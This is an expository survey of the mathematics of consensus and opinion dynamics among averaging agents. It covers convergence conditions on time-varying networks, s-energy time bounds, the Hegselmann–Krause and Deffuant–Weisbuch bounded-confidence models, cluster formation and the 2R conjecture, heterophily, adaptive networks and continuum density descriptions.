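Agents that keep communicating may still fail to agree if the weights they give each other have no positive minimum. Suppose two agents exchange views in every round but give each other weight 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16, and so on. Each round multiplies their gap by 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. The product of these factors is about 0.29, so about 29 per cent of their initial disagreement never disappears.

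### How growing gaps prevent agreement

Moreau's example of failure with one-way links has three agents, which we can call Left, Right and the go-between. Left starts at 0 and the other two start at 1. The go-between interacts with Left and Right in turn. In each interaction, it first spends some rounds moving halfway towards the other agent's state without influencing that agent, and then the two average their states. The number of one-way rounds is 0 in the first interaction, 1 in the second, 2 in the third, and so on.

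| Visit | Host | Rounds of listening | Host's state afterwards | Gap between Left and Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Right | 1 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| 3 | Left | 2 | 0.547 | 0.328 |
| 4 | Right | 3 | 0.854 | 0.308 |

By the time of the exchange, the go-between nearly agrees with its host, so the host's view hardly changes. After p rounds of listening, the exchange multiplies the gap by 1 − 1/2^(p+1). These are the same factors as in the example with shrinking weights, so the gap again tends to 0.29. The go-between keeps moving between Left, which settles near 0.56, and Right, which settles near 0.85.

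If we combine all the links that appear after any given moment, the resulting network is connected and has links in both directions. The one-way theorem does not apply because the visits eventually last longer than any fixed window, and the two-way theorem does not apply because listening in each round is one-way.

Without the listening, the two-way exchanges halve the gap at every visit and all three agents agree on 2/3, so the extra communication prevents agreement. Moreau notes that this loss of convergence can occur only when links are both one-way and changing over time.

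The proof for two-way links shows why they prevent the effect. Suppose the spread stopped short of zero, and consider the agents at the maximum. Until one of them listens to an outsider, no outsider can listen to them, so the outsiders stay below the maximum. However long the wait, the difference is still there at first contact, and an agent at the maximum has to drop.

Agreement fails only if the visits lengthen fast enough. The gap between Left and Right goes to zero exactly when the sum of 1/2^p over all visits is infinite, where p is the number of rounds of listening on each visit. If p is log₂ k on the k-th visit, the terms are 1/k and the sum is infinite, so the agents agree. If p is 2 log₂ k, the terms are 1/k² and the sum is finite, so they don't. On the thousandth visit, p is about 10 in the first case and 20 in the second.

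*Convergence to consensus in multiagent systems and the lengths of inter-communication intervals* (Lorenz, 2011) proves a general condition for consensus. Suppose no positive weight is below δ and the combined links repeatedly complete the same pattern of who reaches whom, with one group of agents reaching everyone. The agents then reach consensus if the k-th repetition takes at most a constant plus log(k)/log(1/δ) rounds. The repetitions can therefore lengthen without bound, but only logarithmically.

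### Weaker conditions when communication fails

In *Consensus of Multiagent Systems Under Communication Failure*, Bentaibi, Caravenna and colleagues (2024) study how little communication is enough for agreement. They work in continuous time, where the rate at which agent j responds to agent k varies between 0 for a broken link and 1 for a full one. Moreau's window condition carries over, so the rates accumulated over every window of some fixed length must form a network in which one agent reaches all the others. *Stability of continuous-time distributed consensus algorithms* proves this and notes that it fails if the rates are unbounded. In the go-between example, an agent with an ever higher rate could do all its one-way listening within a single unit of time.

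Bentaibi and colleagues replace Moreau's condition on every time window with a condition on a sequence of ever-later moments. For each of these moments, they consider the record of every link's strength from then on. If these records settle into a limiting pattern in which one agent reaches everyone through links that never switch off for good, the group reaches consensus. For example, a link could be on from time n² to n² + n and off until (n + 1)². From time 10,000 it works for 100 time units and then fails for 101, and the failures keep getting longer, so no fixed window covers them all. But the working periods also grow, so the records starting at times n² get closer and closer to that of a permanent link. A network of such links that lets one agent reach everyone meets the new condition, though not Moreau's.

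Their second theorem allows even longer failures but requires many more links. In the limiting pattern, at least one agent of every pair must listen to the other directly for a while. In their example, agent 1 listens to agent 2, then to agent 3, and then agent 2 listens to agent 3, each for one time unit. This three-step burst can start at about times 15, 1,618 and 528 million, with the waits growing ever faster, and the agents still reach consensus whatever the other links do, as long as all rates stay bounded. The group could keep its full spread through a burst only if one agent stayed at the top and another at the bottom throughout, and direct contact between those two makes this impossible.

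In Moreau's example, Left and Right never listen to each other. Bentaibi and colleagues give a similar case with four agents in a row that repeat a cycle of contacts. The outer agents start at −1 and 1 and end near −0.52 and 0.52, even though the cycles lengthen slowly. The n-th cycle lasts about 2 log n time units, so the thousandth lasts about 14.

They also compare their theorems with the *cut-balance* condition of Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis, which relaxes the requirement that links run both ways. Cut-balance limits the influence that any set of agents receives from the rest to a fixed multiple of the influence it exerts on them. Some systems satisfy cut-balance but not the new conditions, and others do the reverse. *Exponential convergence of multiagent systems with lack of connection* (2025) adds sufficient conditions for consensus and for flocking, where agents match velocities while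 their positions change. The paper leaves the theoretical minimum level of communication open.

### How long agreement takes

On a fixed network, the time to reduce disagreement to a small tolerance ε is proportional to log(1/ε). On a changing network, this time can be arbitrarily long, because the schedule can include any number of rounds in which nobody communicates. Chazelle (2010), in *The Total s-Energy of a Multiagent System*, therefore counts only the rounds in which some link joins two agents at least ε apart. His results assume two-way links and a minimum weight ρ.

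To bound this count, he introduced the *s-energy*. *The s-Energy and Its Applications* (Chazelle and Karntikoon, 2024) uses the following version. In each round, every link spans a segment of the number line between the states of the two agents it joins, and overlapping segments merge into blocks. Each block contributes its length raised to a power s between 0 and 1, and the s-energy is the sum of these contributions over all rounds. In the paper's example, links that cover the segments [1, 3], [2, 4], [5, 9] and [6, 9] in one round merge into the blocks [1, 4] and [5, 9], which contribute 3^s + 4^s.

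For a whole run, take two agents who start at 0 and 1 and give each other weight 1/4. Their gap is 1, then 1/2, then 1/4, and so on, so the s-energy is

1 + (1/2)^s + (1/4)^s + … = 1/(1 − 2^(−s)).

The s-energy is 2 for s = 1 and about 15 for s = 0.1. Each counted round adds at least ε^s to it, so there are at most (s-energy)/ε^s such rounds. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 2,000 rounds for s = 1 and about 30 for s = 0.1, while the true number is 10. A small s gives a much better bound because it stops the few long links from dominating the many short ones.

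The main theorem of Chazelle and Karntikoon concerns the number of *components*, the separate pieces into which the network falls in a given round, where an isolated agent counts as a piece. If there are never more than m components, the s-energy is at most (c/s)^m × (1/ρ)^(n−1), where c grows in proportion to m times n. Setting s to about 1/log(1/ε) then limits the number of rounds to

C × (log 1/ε)^m,

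where C depends on the number of agents, ρ and m but not on ε. If the network is always connected, m is 1 and the time grows like log(1/ε), as on a fixed network. If only one pair of agents communicates at a time, m is n − 1. That matches the worst case in Chazelle (2018), in *A Sharp Bound on the s-Energy and Its Applications to Averaging Systems*, which grows like the (n − 1)th power of log(1/ε). Before the theorem, it was a puzzle why convergence times jumped from the first power to the (n − 1)th when networks could be disconnected.

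Chazelle's construction of slow systems shows where the extra powers of log(1/ε) come from. Three agents start at (0, 0, 1), with ρ = 1/4. Agents 2 and 3 have one contact and move to 1/4 and 3/4. Then agent 3 is cut off while agents 1 and 2 agree completely, on 1/8. Two agents are again together and one apart, but the gap is now 5/8 instead of 1. Each such cycle removes only three eighths of the gap. Each also contains a complete run of agreement between agents 1 and 2, which takes time proportional to the logarithm of the remaining gap divided by ε. The total time is therefore proportional to the square of log(1/ε). If agents 1 and 2 halve their distance in each round, a tolerance of 0.001 takes 71 rounds and a tolerance of 0.000001 takes 290. On the fixed three-agent line, the spread falls below the same tolerances after 10 and 20 rounds. With a fourth agent, each cycle would contain a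 complete run of the three-agent system, which adds another power.

These bounds are for the worst case, in which an adversary picks the schedule, and the factor (1/ρ)^(n−1) makes them enormous for large groups. They are far smaller if all the matrices share influence weights π, because the influence-weighted average then stays fixed. In that case, for any fixed m, the factor C grows only like a power of n.

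Agents can agree faster when the network changes than when it is fixed. If 100 agents each average with three neighbours in a network drawn at random every round, a formula from Chazelle and Karntikoon gives an expected fall in variance of about 76 per cent a round, so the typical distance from the mean roughly halves every round. On the fixed ring of 100 agents, halving that distance takes 527 rounds.

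### Who chooses the networks?

All these theorems take the sequence of networks as given. The speed bounds hold for every sequence, including those that the agents' own states produce. The conditions for consensus are harder to use when the states shape the network, because nobody can check them before the run. In Vicsek's model, whether the points come within the fixed radius of one another often enough to satisfy Jadbabaie and colleagues' condition depends on their headings, which the theorem is meant to predict. *Multi-agent coordination using nearest neighbor rules* leaves finding conditions that depend only on the starting states to future work.

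It also reports a later result by Jadbabaie for the case in which points exactly at the radius do not count as neighbours. All agents then converge to a common heading if and only if the network stops changing after finitely many steps and the final network is connected. A group that agrees in this model therefore eventually stops changing its links, although the general theorems allow links to change forever. Agents' states can also cut links permanently, as when people listen only to those whose opinions are close to their own.

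## What happens when agents listen only to others whose states are close to their own?

Under *bounded confidence*, the agents' own states determine who hears whom, rather than an outside schedule as in the last section. Each agent averages only the states within a fixed distance of its own, called the *confidence radius*. As their states change, agents gain some neighbours and lose others, so a group can break up its own network. Experiments would have to test whether people have such a radius, but the consequences of having one can be calculated.

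### Two rules

Ulrich Krause proposed the best-known rule, which most writers call the *Hegselmann–Krause model* after him and Rainer Hegselmann. All agents update at once, and each moves to the unweighted average of all states within the radius, including its own. Multiplying all the states and the radius by the same factor only rescales the run, so we can set the radius to 1.

Suppose five agents start at 0, 0.8, 1.6, 3.0 and 3.6. The agent at 0 hears itself and the agent at 0.8, so it moves to 0.4. The agent at 0.8 hears the first three and stays where it is. The agent at 1.6 is too far from the one at 3.0 to hear it, 1.4 away, so it averages with the agent at 0.8 and moves to 1.2. The last two agents hear each other and meet at 3.3. In the second round, the agents at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 all hear one another and move to 0.8. The run ends there, with clusters at 0.8 and 3.3.

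In the *Deffuant–Weisbuch model*, two agents meet at random in each round. If their states lie within the radius of each other, each agent moves towards the other by the same fraction μ of the gap, with μ at most 1/2. Otherwise neither moves.

The two rules can lead the same group to different outcomes. Three Hegselmann–Krause agents at 0, 0.8 and 1.6 agree on 0.8 in two rounds. Deffuant–Weisbuch agents with μ = 1/2 never agree from this start, because the first neighbouring pair to meet moves to its midpoint, 0.4 or 1.2, and the third agent is then 1.2 away from both, too far to interact. If μ is 0.1, a first meeting between the agents at 0 and 0.8 moves them only to 0.08 and 0.72, and the whole group can still agree.

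The Deffuant–Weisbuch rule preserves the mean because the two interacting agents move by equal and opposite amounts. The Hegselmann–Krause rule can change it, because agents with many neighbours give each of them less weight. For example, under this rule, four agents starting at 0, 0, 0.9 and 1.8 have an initial mean of 0.675 but agree on about 0.63.

A small change in the radius usually has no effect on the outcome, but occasionally it has a large one. *Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics* (2025) proves that, for a given start, the outcome changes at only finitely many radii. To find the next one, we run the model and note the smallest distance that ever separates two agents who can't hear each other. The run stays the same until the radius reaches that distance. In the example with five agents, this distance is 1.4, between the agents that start at 1.6 and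 3.0. Every radius from 0.81 to 1.39 gives the clusters at 0.8 and 3.3, but at 1.41 all five agents agree on about 1.78.

### How a connected group tears itself apart

Ten agents start at 0, one at 0.9, one at 1.8 and ten at 2.7. Neighboring positions are 0.9 apart, close enough for influence to travel from any agent to any other. If these links stayed fixed, the group would agree on 1.35.

Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule, the agent at 0.9 averages ten states of 0, its own 0.9 and one state of 1.8, and moves to 2.7/12 = 0.225. The agent at 1.8 likewise moves to 2.475. These two agents were the only link between the two crowds, and they are now 2.25 apart. The crowds move only slightly, to about 0.08 and 2.62. In the next round each side merges, at about 0.09 and 2.61, and the two sides never interact again.

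### Why the states always settle

When all agents have the same radius, every link runs both ways. Each agent also gives itself some weight, and every positive weight is at least 1/n, where n is the number of agents. Moreau's theorem for two-way links therefore applies to any set of agents who keep making contact. After some round, the only links that appear are those that recur forever. These links divide the agents into connected groups, and the states in each group converge to a common value. The remaining question is how many clusters form.

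Blondel, Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis (2008), in *On Krause's multi-agent consensus model with state-dependent connectivity*, give a direct proof for states on a line. They first show that agents never change their order. If agent i is below agent j, the agents that only i hears are below those that both hear, and those are below the agents that only j hears. The average of i's neighbours therefore can't exceed the average of j's.

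A gap of 1 or more between two adjacent agents never closes, because the lower one hears nobody above it and the upper one hears nobody below it. As in every averaging system, the lowest state converges to some limit. Other agents may converge to the same limit. If the next agent above them stayed less than 1 away forever, it would keep pulling them away from that limit, so a gap of at least 1 must eventually open. The same argument then applies to the agents above the gap.

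The final clusters are therefore at least 1 apart, and the group reaches them in finite time. Once the members of a cluster all listen to one another and to nobody else, they compute the same average and agree exactly in the next round. On most fixed networks, the spread keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

In two dimensions, agents that are too far apart to hear each other can later come within range. *On the Convergence of the Hegselmann-Krause System* (Bhattacharyya, Braverman and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which agents hear others at distance 1 or less and start at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1/2, 1). The third agent is about 1.12 from each of the others, so it hears neither. After one round, the first two both move to (1/2, 0), which is exactly 1 from the third, so all three can now hear each other.

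### How many clusters form?

Agents that start on an interval of length 10 could form up to 11 clusters if the clusters only had to be 1 apart, but simulations produce far fewer. Blondel and colleagues spread agents evenly, 5,000 per unit of length, and increased the length of the interval. All agents ended in one cluster until the length reached about 5.1. Beyond that, the number of clusters grew by slightly less than one for every two units of length. On a scale from 0 to 1, an evenly spread population therefore needs an interaction radius of about 0.2 to agree.

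When agents start evenly spread over an interval, they begin to split into clusters at the ends. An agent in the middle hears equally many agents on either side and does not move. The agent at 0 hears only the states from 0 to 1 and moves to their average, 1/2. Agents therefore gather near the end of the interval and pull in others within their reach, until a gap wider than 1 separates them from the rest. The remaining agents now have a new edge, and the process repeats. Blondel and colleagues simulated agents spread over a line that starts at one edge and continues indefinitely, with 100 agents per unit of length, and successive clusters formed about 2.2 apart.

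They could prove only part of this. With many evenly spaced agents, the lowest state is close to 1/2 after one round and 11/12 after two, and the highest state moves inwards by the same amounts. If the number of agents is odd, the middle one never moves from L/2, and once every other agent is within 1 of it, they must all end there. They are all that close within two rounds if L is below about 3.83, because L/2 − 11/12 is then less than 1. More rounds of the same calculation would raise this bound towards the observed 5.1.

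The spacing is also irregular. In a run with a million agents on an interval of length 1,000, some gaps were as large as 4 and others as small as 1.5. Blondel and colleagues could not tell whether the model itself or rounding errors caused these irregularities.

### Why gaps below 2 rarely last

Suppose a run ends with 100 agents at 0 and 100 at 1.5. The clusters can't hear each other, so nothing moves. If one agent is added at 0.75, it hears both clusters and stays halfway between them, while each cluster moves slightly towards it. The gap between the clusters shrinks by about 1 per cent a round and falls below 1 after 41 rounds. The clusters then hear each other and merge. With 1,000 agents in each cluster, one added agent is still enough to make them merge, but the gap takes 406 rounds to fall below 1.

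Blondel and colleagues call an equilibrium *stable* if an extra agent of very small weight can cause only a very small change. They prove that this depends on the distance between clusters and on their sizes. For two clusters of sizes A and B, with A the larger, the distance must exceed

1 + B/A.

If the sizes are equal, a distance of exactly 2 is also enough.

The newcomer moves to the clusters' centre of mass, which is nearer the larger one. If this point is within 1 of both clusters, the newcomer stays in contact with both and slowly draws them together. If it is more than 1 from the smaller cluster, the newcomer loses contact with it and joins the larger one. The centre of mass of two equal clusters is their midpoint, so they have to be 2 apart to stay separate. If one cluster is ten times the size of the other, a distance of 1.1 is enough.

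In a large crowd, a few agents usually remain between two forming clusters and have the same effect as the newcomer. Blondel and colleagues drew starting states from a distribution that placed more agents near one end. With 501 agents, the run ended with clusters of 152 and 349 agents, 1.399 apart, just below the 1.436 needed for stability. With 5,001 agents, two clusters again began to form, but the few agents between them pulled them together. Blondel and colleagues conjecture that, for starting states drawn independently from a bounded, continuous density on one interval, the probability of a stable outcome tends to 1 as the group grows.

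### The 2R conjecture

For a general radius R, the observation that large groups of agents end in clusters about 2R apart is known as the *2R conjecture*. In 2012, Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote that a proof was still well beyond anyone's understanding of the system.

*The 2R-Conjecture for the Hegselmann--Krause Model* (2025) proves that the expected gap between adjacent clusters converges to 2R as the density of agents goes to infinity. This is the first proof for the original model. Earlier work concentrated on approximations, such as *Noisy Hegselmann-Krause Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017), which adds noise and describes the population by a density.

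The theorem concerns the average gap, so equal numbers of 1.5R and 2.5R gaps would also satisfy it. A stronger conjecture in the same work, that the clusters approach an evenly spaced grid with a spacing of 2R, would rule this out. Simulations support the conjecture, but nobody has proved it. The theorem also doesn't explain the gap of 2.2 in the simulations of Blondel and colleagues, where the clusters separated one by one from an edge.

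### How long it takes

Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that n agents on a line stop moving within a number of rounds proportional to n³. Their proof follows the lowest agent that has not yet stopped for good. Within any two rounds, this agent joins another agent, stops, or moves up by at least 1/(2n²). The group can be assumed to start on an interval no longer than n, because a longer interval must contain a gap that splits the group into independent parts. Such upward moves can therefore happen at most 2n³ times, and the run ends within 2(n + 2n³) rounds. The bound for the five agents in the first example is 510 rounds, and they needed two.

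Bhattacharyya and colleagues got their lower bound for the line from n agents spaced exactly 1 apart, which take a number of rounds proportional to n to settle. Edvin Wedin and Peter Hegarty later raised the bound to order n² with a dumbbell-shaped starting position. It has a pile of n agents at −1/n, one agent at each of 0, 1, 2, …, n, and another pile of n agents at n + 1/n. The agent at 0 hears the pile below it and the single agent at 1. The pile's total pull of −1 cancels the single agent's pull of +1, so the agent at 0 stays where it is. The pile hears only one agent outside itself and moves up by about 1/n² a round. The single agents also shift inwards as the piles move, so it takes on the order of n² rounds before a pile is close enough to hear a second agent. The worst case on a line is somewhere between order n² and order n³.

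Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove a quadratic lower bound on convergence time in two dimensions by placing n agents at the corners of a regular polygon with sides of length 1. Each agent hears only the two next to it, and the polygon shrinks so slowly that the agents need at least n²/28 rounds to converge. Their upper bound in higher dimensions is a much higher power of n.

### Agents with different radii

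If agents have different radii, one may hear another that doesn't hear it. Most of the arguments above then fail. For example, agents can overtake one another. If agents at 0, 0.1 and 1.5 have radii 2, 0.05 and 0.05, the first averages all three states and jumps to 0.53, past the second, which doesn't move. Moreau's theorem for two-way links no longer applies, and his theorem for one-way links requires regular contact, which these agents may not have.

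Researchers nevertheless expected such groups to settle. Lorenz conjectured this in his doctoral thesis, and years of simulations seemed to support it. Chazelle and Wang (2015), in *Inertial Hegselmann-Krause Systems*, proved it for groups in which some agents are closed-minded (radius 0) and the others share one radius.

The conjecture is false. Etesami and Touri (2026), in *Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics Need Not Converge*, give six agents on a line that repeat the same ten states for ever. Two agents sit at 0 and 1 with a radius of 0.001 and never move. Two "narrow" agents have a radius of 0.25 and two "wide" agents a radius of 0.59. The right half of the group always mirrors the left, so the left half is enough to follow the cycle:

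| Round | Left narrow agent | Left wide agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.139 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.252 |
| 6 | 0.086 | 0.251 |
| 7 | 0.112 | 0.271 |
| 8 | 0.128 | 0.278 |
| 9 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.400 |

At first the left wide agent hears everyone except the agent at 1. These five states add up to 2, so it stays at 0.4. The left narrow agent hears only itself and the agent at 0, so its state halves each round. Its mirror image on the right therefore moves towards 1, and in round 4 it passes out of the left wide agent's reach. The left wide agent then drops to 0.252, where the left narrow agent can hear it. The narrow agent climbs again, which brings its mirror image back within the wide agent's reach, and the wide agent returns to 0.4.

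Etesami and Touri also prove that no group on a line can alternate between just two states. A group in three or more dimensions can, as *Cycles of Arbitrary Period in Multidimensional Heterogeneous Hegselmann–Krause Dynamics* (Proskurnikov and Zabarianska, 2026) shows with five agents. The distance between two agents is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. Four agents with small radii stay at (0, 0, 0), (9, 0, 0), (0, 9, 0) and (0, 0, 9). A fifth has a radius of 10.5 and starts at (1, 1, 1). It is 3 from the first agent and 10 from each of the others, so it averages all five states and moves to (2, 2, 2). There it is 6 from the first agent but 11 from each of the others, so it averages only its own state and the first agent's, and returns to (1, 1, 1).

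Similar constructions give cycles of any length, but they don't work with ordinary straight-line distance. Proskurnikov and Zabarianska also prove that no group of four or fewer agents can cycle, in any number of dimensions and for any way of measuring distance.

Cycles can also occur if the radius determines whom an agent can influence instead of whom it hears. Hegarty, Ognissanti and Wedin (2026), in *Non-convergence in heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause dynamics*, give an example with 53 agents whose states approach a cycle that repeats every 55 rounds. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 found it after the researchers suggested looking for clusters of different sizes. The example still works after small changes to all the starting states and radii. How often randomly chosen groups behave this way is an open question.

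The problem does not arise when agents meet in random pairs. *Convergence of the Heterogeneous Deffuant-Weisbuch Model* (2024) proves that the Deffuant–Weisbuch model converges even when the agents' radii differ. One step of the proof constructs a sequence of meetings that brings a whole set of agents within one agent's radius. Because the pairs are random, such a sequence eventually occurs, whereas the Hegselmann–Krause rule is deterministic and can repeat itself forever.

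### Listening less to close neighbours

So far every agent within the radius has had the same pull. Motsch and Tadmor found that agents agree more easily when neighbors whose states are farther apart pull harder on one another than those whose states are close.

In their simulation from the first section, 100 agents on an interval of length 10 ended in four clusters. Motsch and Tadmor then ran it again from the same start and changed only the pull of neighbours within a distance of about 0.71, which they cut to a tenth. All 100 agents agreed. They call this preference for more distant neighbours *heterophily*, and it has a graded effect:

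| Pull of far neighbours relative to close ones | Clusters |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 |

In repeated runs from random starts, the average number of clusters fell steadily as the ratio increased, approaching 1 at a ratio of about 10. In two dimensions, with 1,000 agents on a square, a ratio of 10 reduced the number of clusters from 17 to 5.

When all neighbours pull equally, agents collapse onto those closest to them, leaving gaps wider than the interaction radius of 1. When close neighbours pull weakly, agents form a row of small groups about 0.7 apart. If two of these groups drift further apart, each enters the zone where the other pulls at full strength, and they move back. In Motsch and Tadmor's test with evenly spaced agents, a starting gap of 0.9 shrank to about 0.7, and a gap of 0.6 grew to about 0.7. Since 0.7 is less than the radius, the groups still interact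 and gradually merge.

A version of this holds for a chain in which each agent responds only to the agents immediately before and after it. If the pull never weakens with distance inside the radius, and every gap starts below the radius, the chain stays connected and the agents agree on their mean. The proof shows that the largest gap can't grow, because the two agents on either side of it pull on each other at least as hard as their other neighbours pull on them.

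Agreement can fail without the condition on the pull. In another of their examples, the pull fades smoothly to zero at a distance of 1. Five agents with suitable starting states stay connected for ever but converge to −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. The links between the three groups become too weak to close the remaining gaps, as in the last section's example with shrinking weights.

For agents with many neighbours, the evidence comes from simulations, and heterophily does not hold every group together. In the example with two crowds of ten, the group still splits if we cut each agent's weights on itself and on close neighbours to a tenth. The agent at 0.9 hears ten distant agents at 0 and only one at 1.8, so it moves to 0.17, while its counterpart moves to 2.53.

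### When agents also choose their contacts

In the models so far, any two agents can hear each other if their states are close enough. In real social networks, people hear only those they know, but they can drop a contact and find another. *Consensus formation on adaptive networks* (Kozma and Barrat, 2007) combines the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule with such a network. Opinions start at random between 0 and 1, and each agent has ten contacts on average. At each step, a random agent meets one of its contacts. With probability w, the agent replaces this contact with a random new one if their opinions differ by more than the radius, here called the tolerance. With probability 1 − w, both move to the midpoint of their opinions if these are within the tolerance.

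On a fixed network (w = 0), one dominant cluster forms if the tolerance is above about 0.256. Some small groups remain outside it, because agents with compatible opinions may have no path of compatible contacts between them. Below 0.256, several large clusters form, and the number of tiny groups grows in proportion to the population. If the tolerance is d, an agent with k contacts starts with about 2dk compatible ones on average. No large cluster forms if this average is below about 1, which for ten contacts means a tolerance below about 0.05.

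Rewiring makes consensus harder because agents can leave contacts who might have drawn them into a single cluster, and the tolerance needed for consensus rises with w. But it also nearly eliminates tiny groups, because an isolated agent can keep searching until it finds someone compatible. Large clusters then form even at very low tolerances. When the run ends, no links remain between clusters.

Kozma and Barrat (2008), in *Consensus formation on coevolving networks*, found that a cluster close to splitting often consists of communities joined by only a few links. The process takes longer when rewiring is slow, because the final stage consists of cutting the remaining links between clusters that already disagree.

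The 2007 study includes a softer rule, under which agents whose states differ by more than the tolerance still compromise occasionally, with a probability that falls as the gap grows. On a fixed network, everyone eventually agrees whatever the tolerance, because any two contacts will compromise at some point. With rewiring, the population still splits at low tolerances. Splitting therefore depends on a sharp cut-off in listening when the network is fixed, but not when agents can rewire.

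### Judging others by their contacts

People may also trust or distrust someone because of that person's friends. Krishnagopal and Porter (2025), in *Bounded-confidence models of opinion dynamics with neighborhood effects*, build this into both bounded-confidence models. When agent i meets agent j, it compares its own opinion with j's opinion and with the mean opinion of j's contacts. It listens if

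σ × (distance to j) + (1 − σ) × (distance to the mean of j's contacts)

is less than the radius. If it listens, it moves towards j's own opinion. With σ = 1 this is the ordinary model, and with σ = 0 only the contacts matter.

Suppose σ is 0, the radius is 0.1, and an agent at 0.2 meets one at 0.8 whose contacts average 0.25. The first agent listens because 0.25 is within 0.1 of its own opinion, although the two agents' opinions are 0.6 apart. If it moves three tenths of the way, it jumps to 0.38. The second agent listens only if the first one's contacts average within 0.1 of 0.8, so influence can run one way even though every agent has the same radius. Agents' opinions can change order, gaps wider than the radius can close, and an agent can jump from one cluster to another. The proof that equal radii always lead to settled clusters no longer applies.

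Krishnagopal and Porter simulated a version based on random pairs, with rewiring that favours agents with similar opinions or similar contacts. In some runs a cluster was still moving after 2,000 steps, and in one of these runs the opinions in the cluster swung between about 0.45 and 0.75. The final number of clusters depended mainly on the radius. It fell steeply as the radius rose from 0 to 0.1, and at radii of about 0.4 and above the largest cluster contained nearly all agents. The weight σ and the threshold for dropping a contact made little difference. These results are averages over five runs with 50 agents each. Networks of 100, 200 and 400 agents had clusters of similar relative sizes, but larger networks took longer to settle, and the runs with 400 agents and σ = 0 had not settled when the simulation stopped at 2,000 steps.

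## How can a very large population be described as a whole, and what does noise do to it?

Following N agents individually means computing up to N² pulls between agents at every moment, or a trillion for a million agents. A macroscopic description instead follows the distribution of states across the population. This distribution obeys its own equation, which gives results that are hard to get by following each agent, such as how far apart clusters form and how much noise they can withstand.

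### From agents to a density

Suppose all agents follow the same rule, and the pull between two of them depends only on the distance between their states:

dx_i/dt = (1/N) Σ_j φ(|x_j − x_i|) (x_j − x_i).

The *influence function* φ sets the strength of the pull at each distance. If φ is always 1, each agent gives all the others equal weight. If φ is 1 up to a distance R and 0 beyond it, the rule is a continuous-time form of bounded confidence with radius R.

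The density ρ(t, x) shows where the agents are. At time t, the share of agents with states between a and b is the area under ρ between a and b, and the total area is 1. Dividing a sum over all agents by N gives an average over the population, so with a density the sum becomes an integral. The velocity of an agent at x is therefore

u(t, x) = ∫ φ(|y − x|) (y − x) ρ(t, y) dy.

All agents at x move at this velocity, because the pull depends on where the other agents are and not on who they are.

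Now count the agents that pass a fixed point a. In a short time dt, the agents that pass it from the left are those within a distance u(a) dt of it, which is a share ρ(a) u(a) dt of the population. The share between a and b grows by what enters at a and shrinks by what leaves at b:

d/dt ∫_a^b ρ dx = ρ(a) u(a) − ρ(b) u(b).

Dividing by b − a and letting b approach a gives the *transport equation*,

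∂ρ/∂t + ∂(ρu)/∂x = 0,

or ∂ρ/∂t + div(ρu) = 0 if the states are vectors. Fluid mechanics uses the same equation to express that matter neither appears nor disappears. Here the velocity at a point depends on the density everywhere within reach of that point.

### When everyone hears everyone

If φ is always 1, the integral for the velocity reduces to u = m − x, where m is the population mean. Every agent moves towards the mean at a speed equal to its distance from it.

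The mean stays constant, because the pulls between any two agents cancel. The variance V is the average of (x − m)², so

dV/dt = ∫ 2(x − m) u ρ dx = −2V,

and V falls as e^(−2t). The typical distance from the mean falls as e^(−t) and halves every 0.69 time units. The algebraic connectivity gives the same rate, since it is 1 for a complete network with a rate of 1/N on every link.

For example, if the agents start evenly spread between 0 and 1, they stay evenly spread over an interval that shrinks toward 0.5. After three time units, this interval runs from about 0.475 to 0.525, and the density within it has risen from 1 to about 20.

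### Consensus and clusters as point masses

The density grows taller and narrower, and in the limit the whole population is at one point. No ordinary function has all its area at a single point, so mathematicians describe this limit with a *point mass* instead. Consensus is a single point mass. If the population splits, there is one for each cluster, equal in size to that cluster's share of the agents.

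Canuto, Fagnani and Tilli, in *A Eulerian approach to the analysis of rendez-vous algorithms*, set up the transport equation so that it also applies to point masses. A group of N agents is then a special case, represented by N point masses of size 1/N, and satisfies the equation exactly. The only approximation is to replace the agents' actual starting states with a smooth density.

They prove that the population always converges to point masses at least R apart, in any number of dimensions. The proof requires an influence function that varies continuously and reaches zero at distance R, so it does not cover the sharp cut-off of the Hegselmann–Krause rule. Their simulations behaved similarly, however, when the function was close to a sharp cut-off. The theorem does not give the number of point masses.

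In two or more dimensions, the final number of clusters is known if the starting density looks the same after every rotation about some centre. The limit must have the same symmetry, and a finite set of separate points can have it only if it is a single point at the centre. An evenly filled disc therefore ends in consensus, even if it is a hundred times wider than R. But a thousand agents placed at random on the disc would be only roughly symmetric, and small irregularities can grow, so the group could easily end in several clusters.

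### How many clusters a density forms

Ben-Naim, Krapivsky and Redner, in *Bifurcations and Patterns in Compromise Processes*, computed the clusters for agents that meet in random pairs. This is the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule with μ = 1/2, so two agents less than 1 apart both move to their midpoint. Agents jump here instead of flowing, so the equation counts arrivals and departures:

∂P/∂t = 2 ∫ P(y) P(2x − y) dy − P(x) ∫ P(y) dy,

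where P is the density. The first integral covers pairs whose midpoint is x, so y lies within 1/2 of x. The second covers everyone within 1 of x, any of whom can draw an agent away from x.

They started with an even density between −Δ and Δ and solved the equation numerically for many values of Δ. Rescaled to opinions between 0 and 1, the results up to the fourth change in the pattern are:

| Confidence radius | Final clusters |
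|---|---|
| above 0.5 | one |
| 0.267 to 0.5 | one large, two tiny ones near the ends |
| 0.222 to 0.267 | two large, two tiny ones near the ends |
| 0.152 to 0.222 | as above, plus a central cluster that is tiny when it first appears |

The same three kinds of change then recur in the same order each time Δ increases by about 2.155. Large clusters end up about 2.155 apart, with a tiny cluster between each neighbouring pair.

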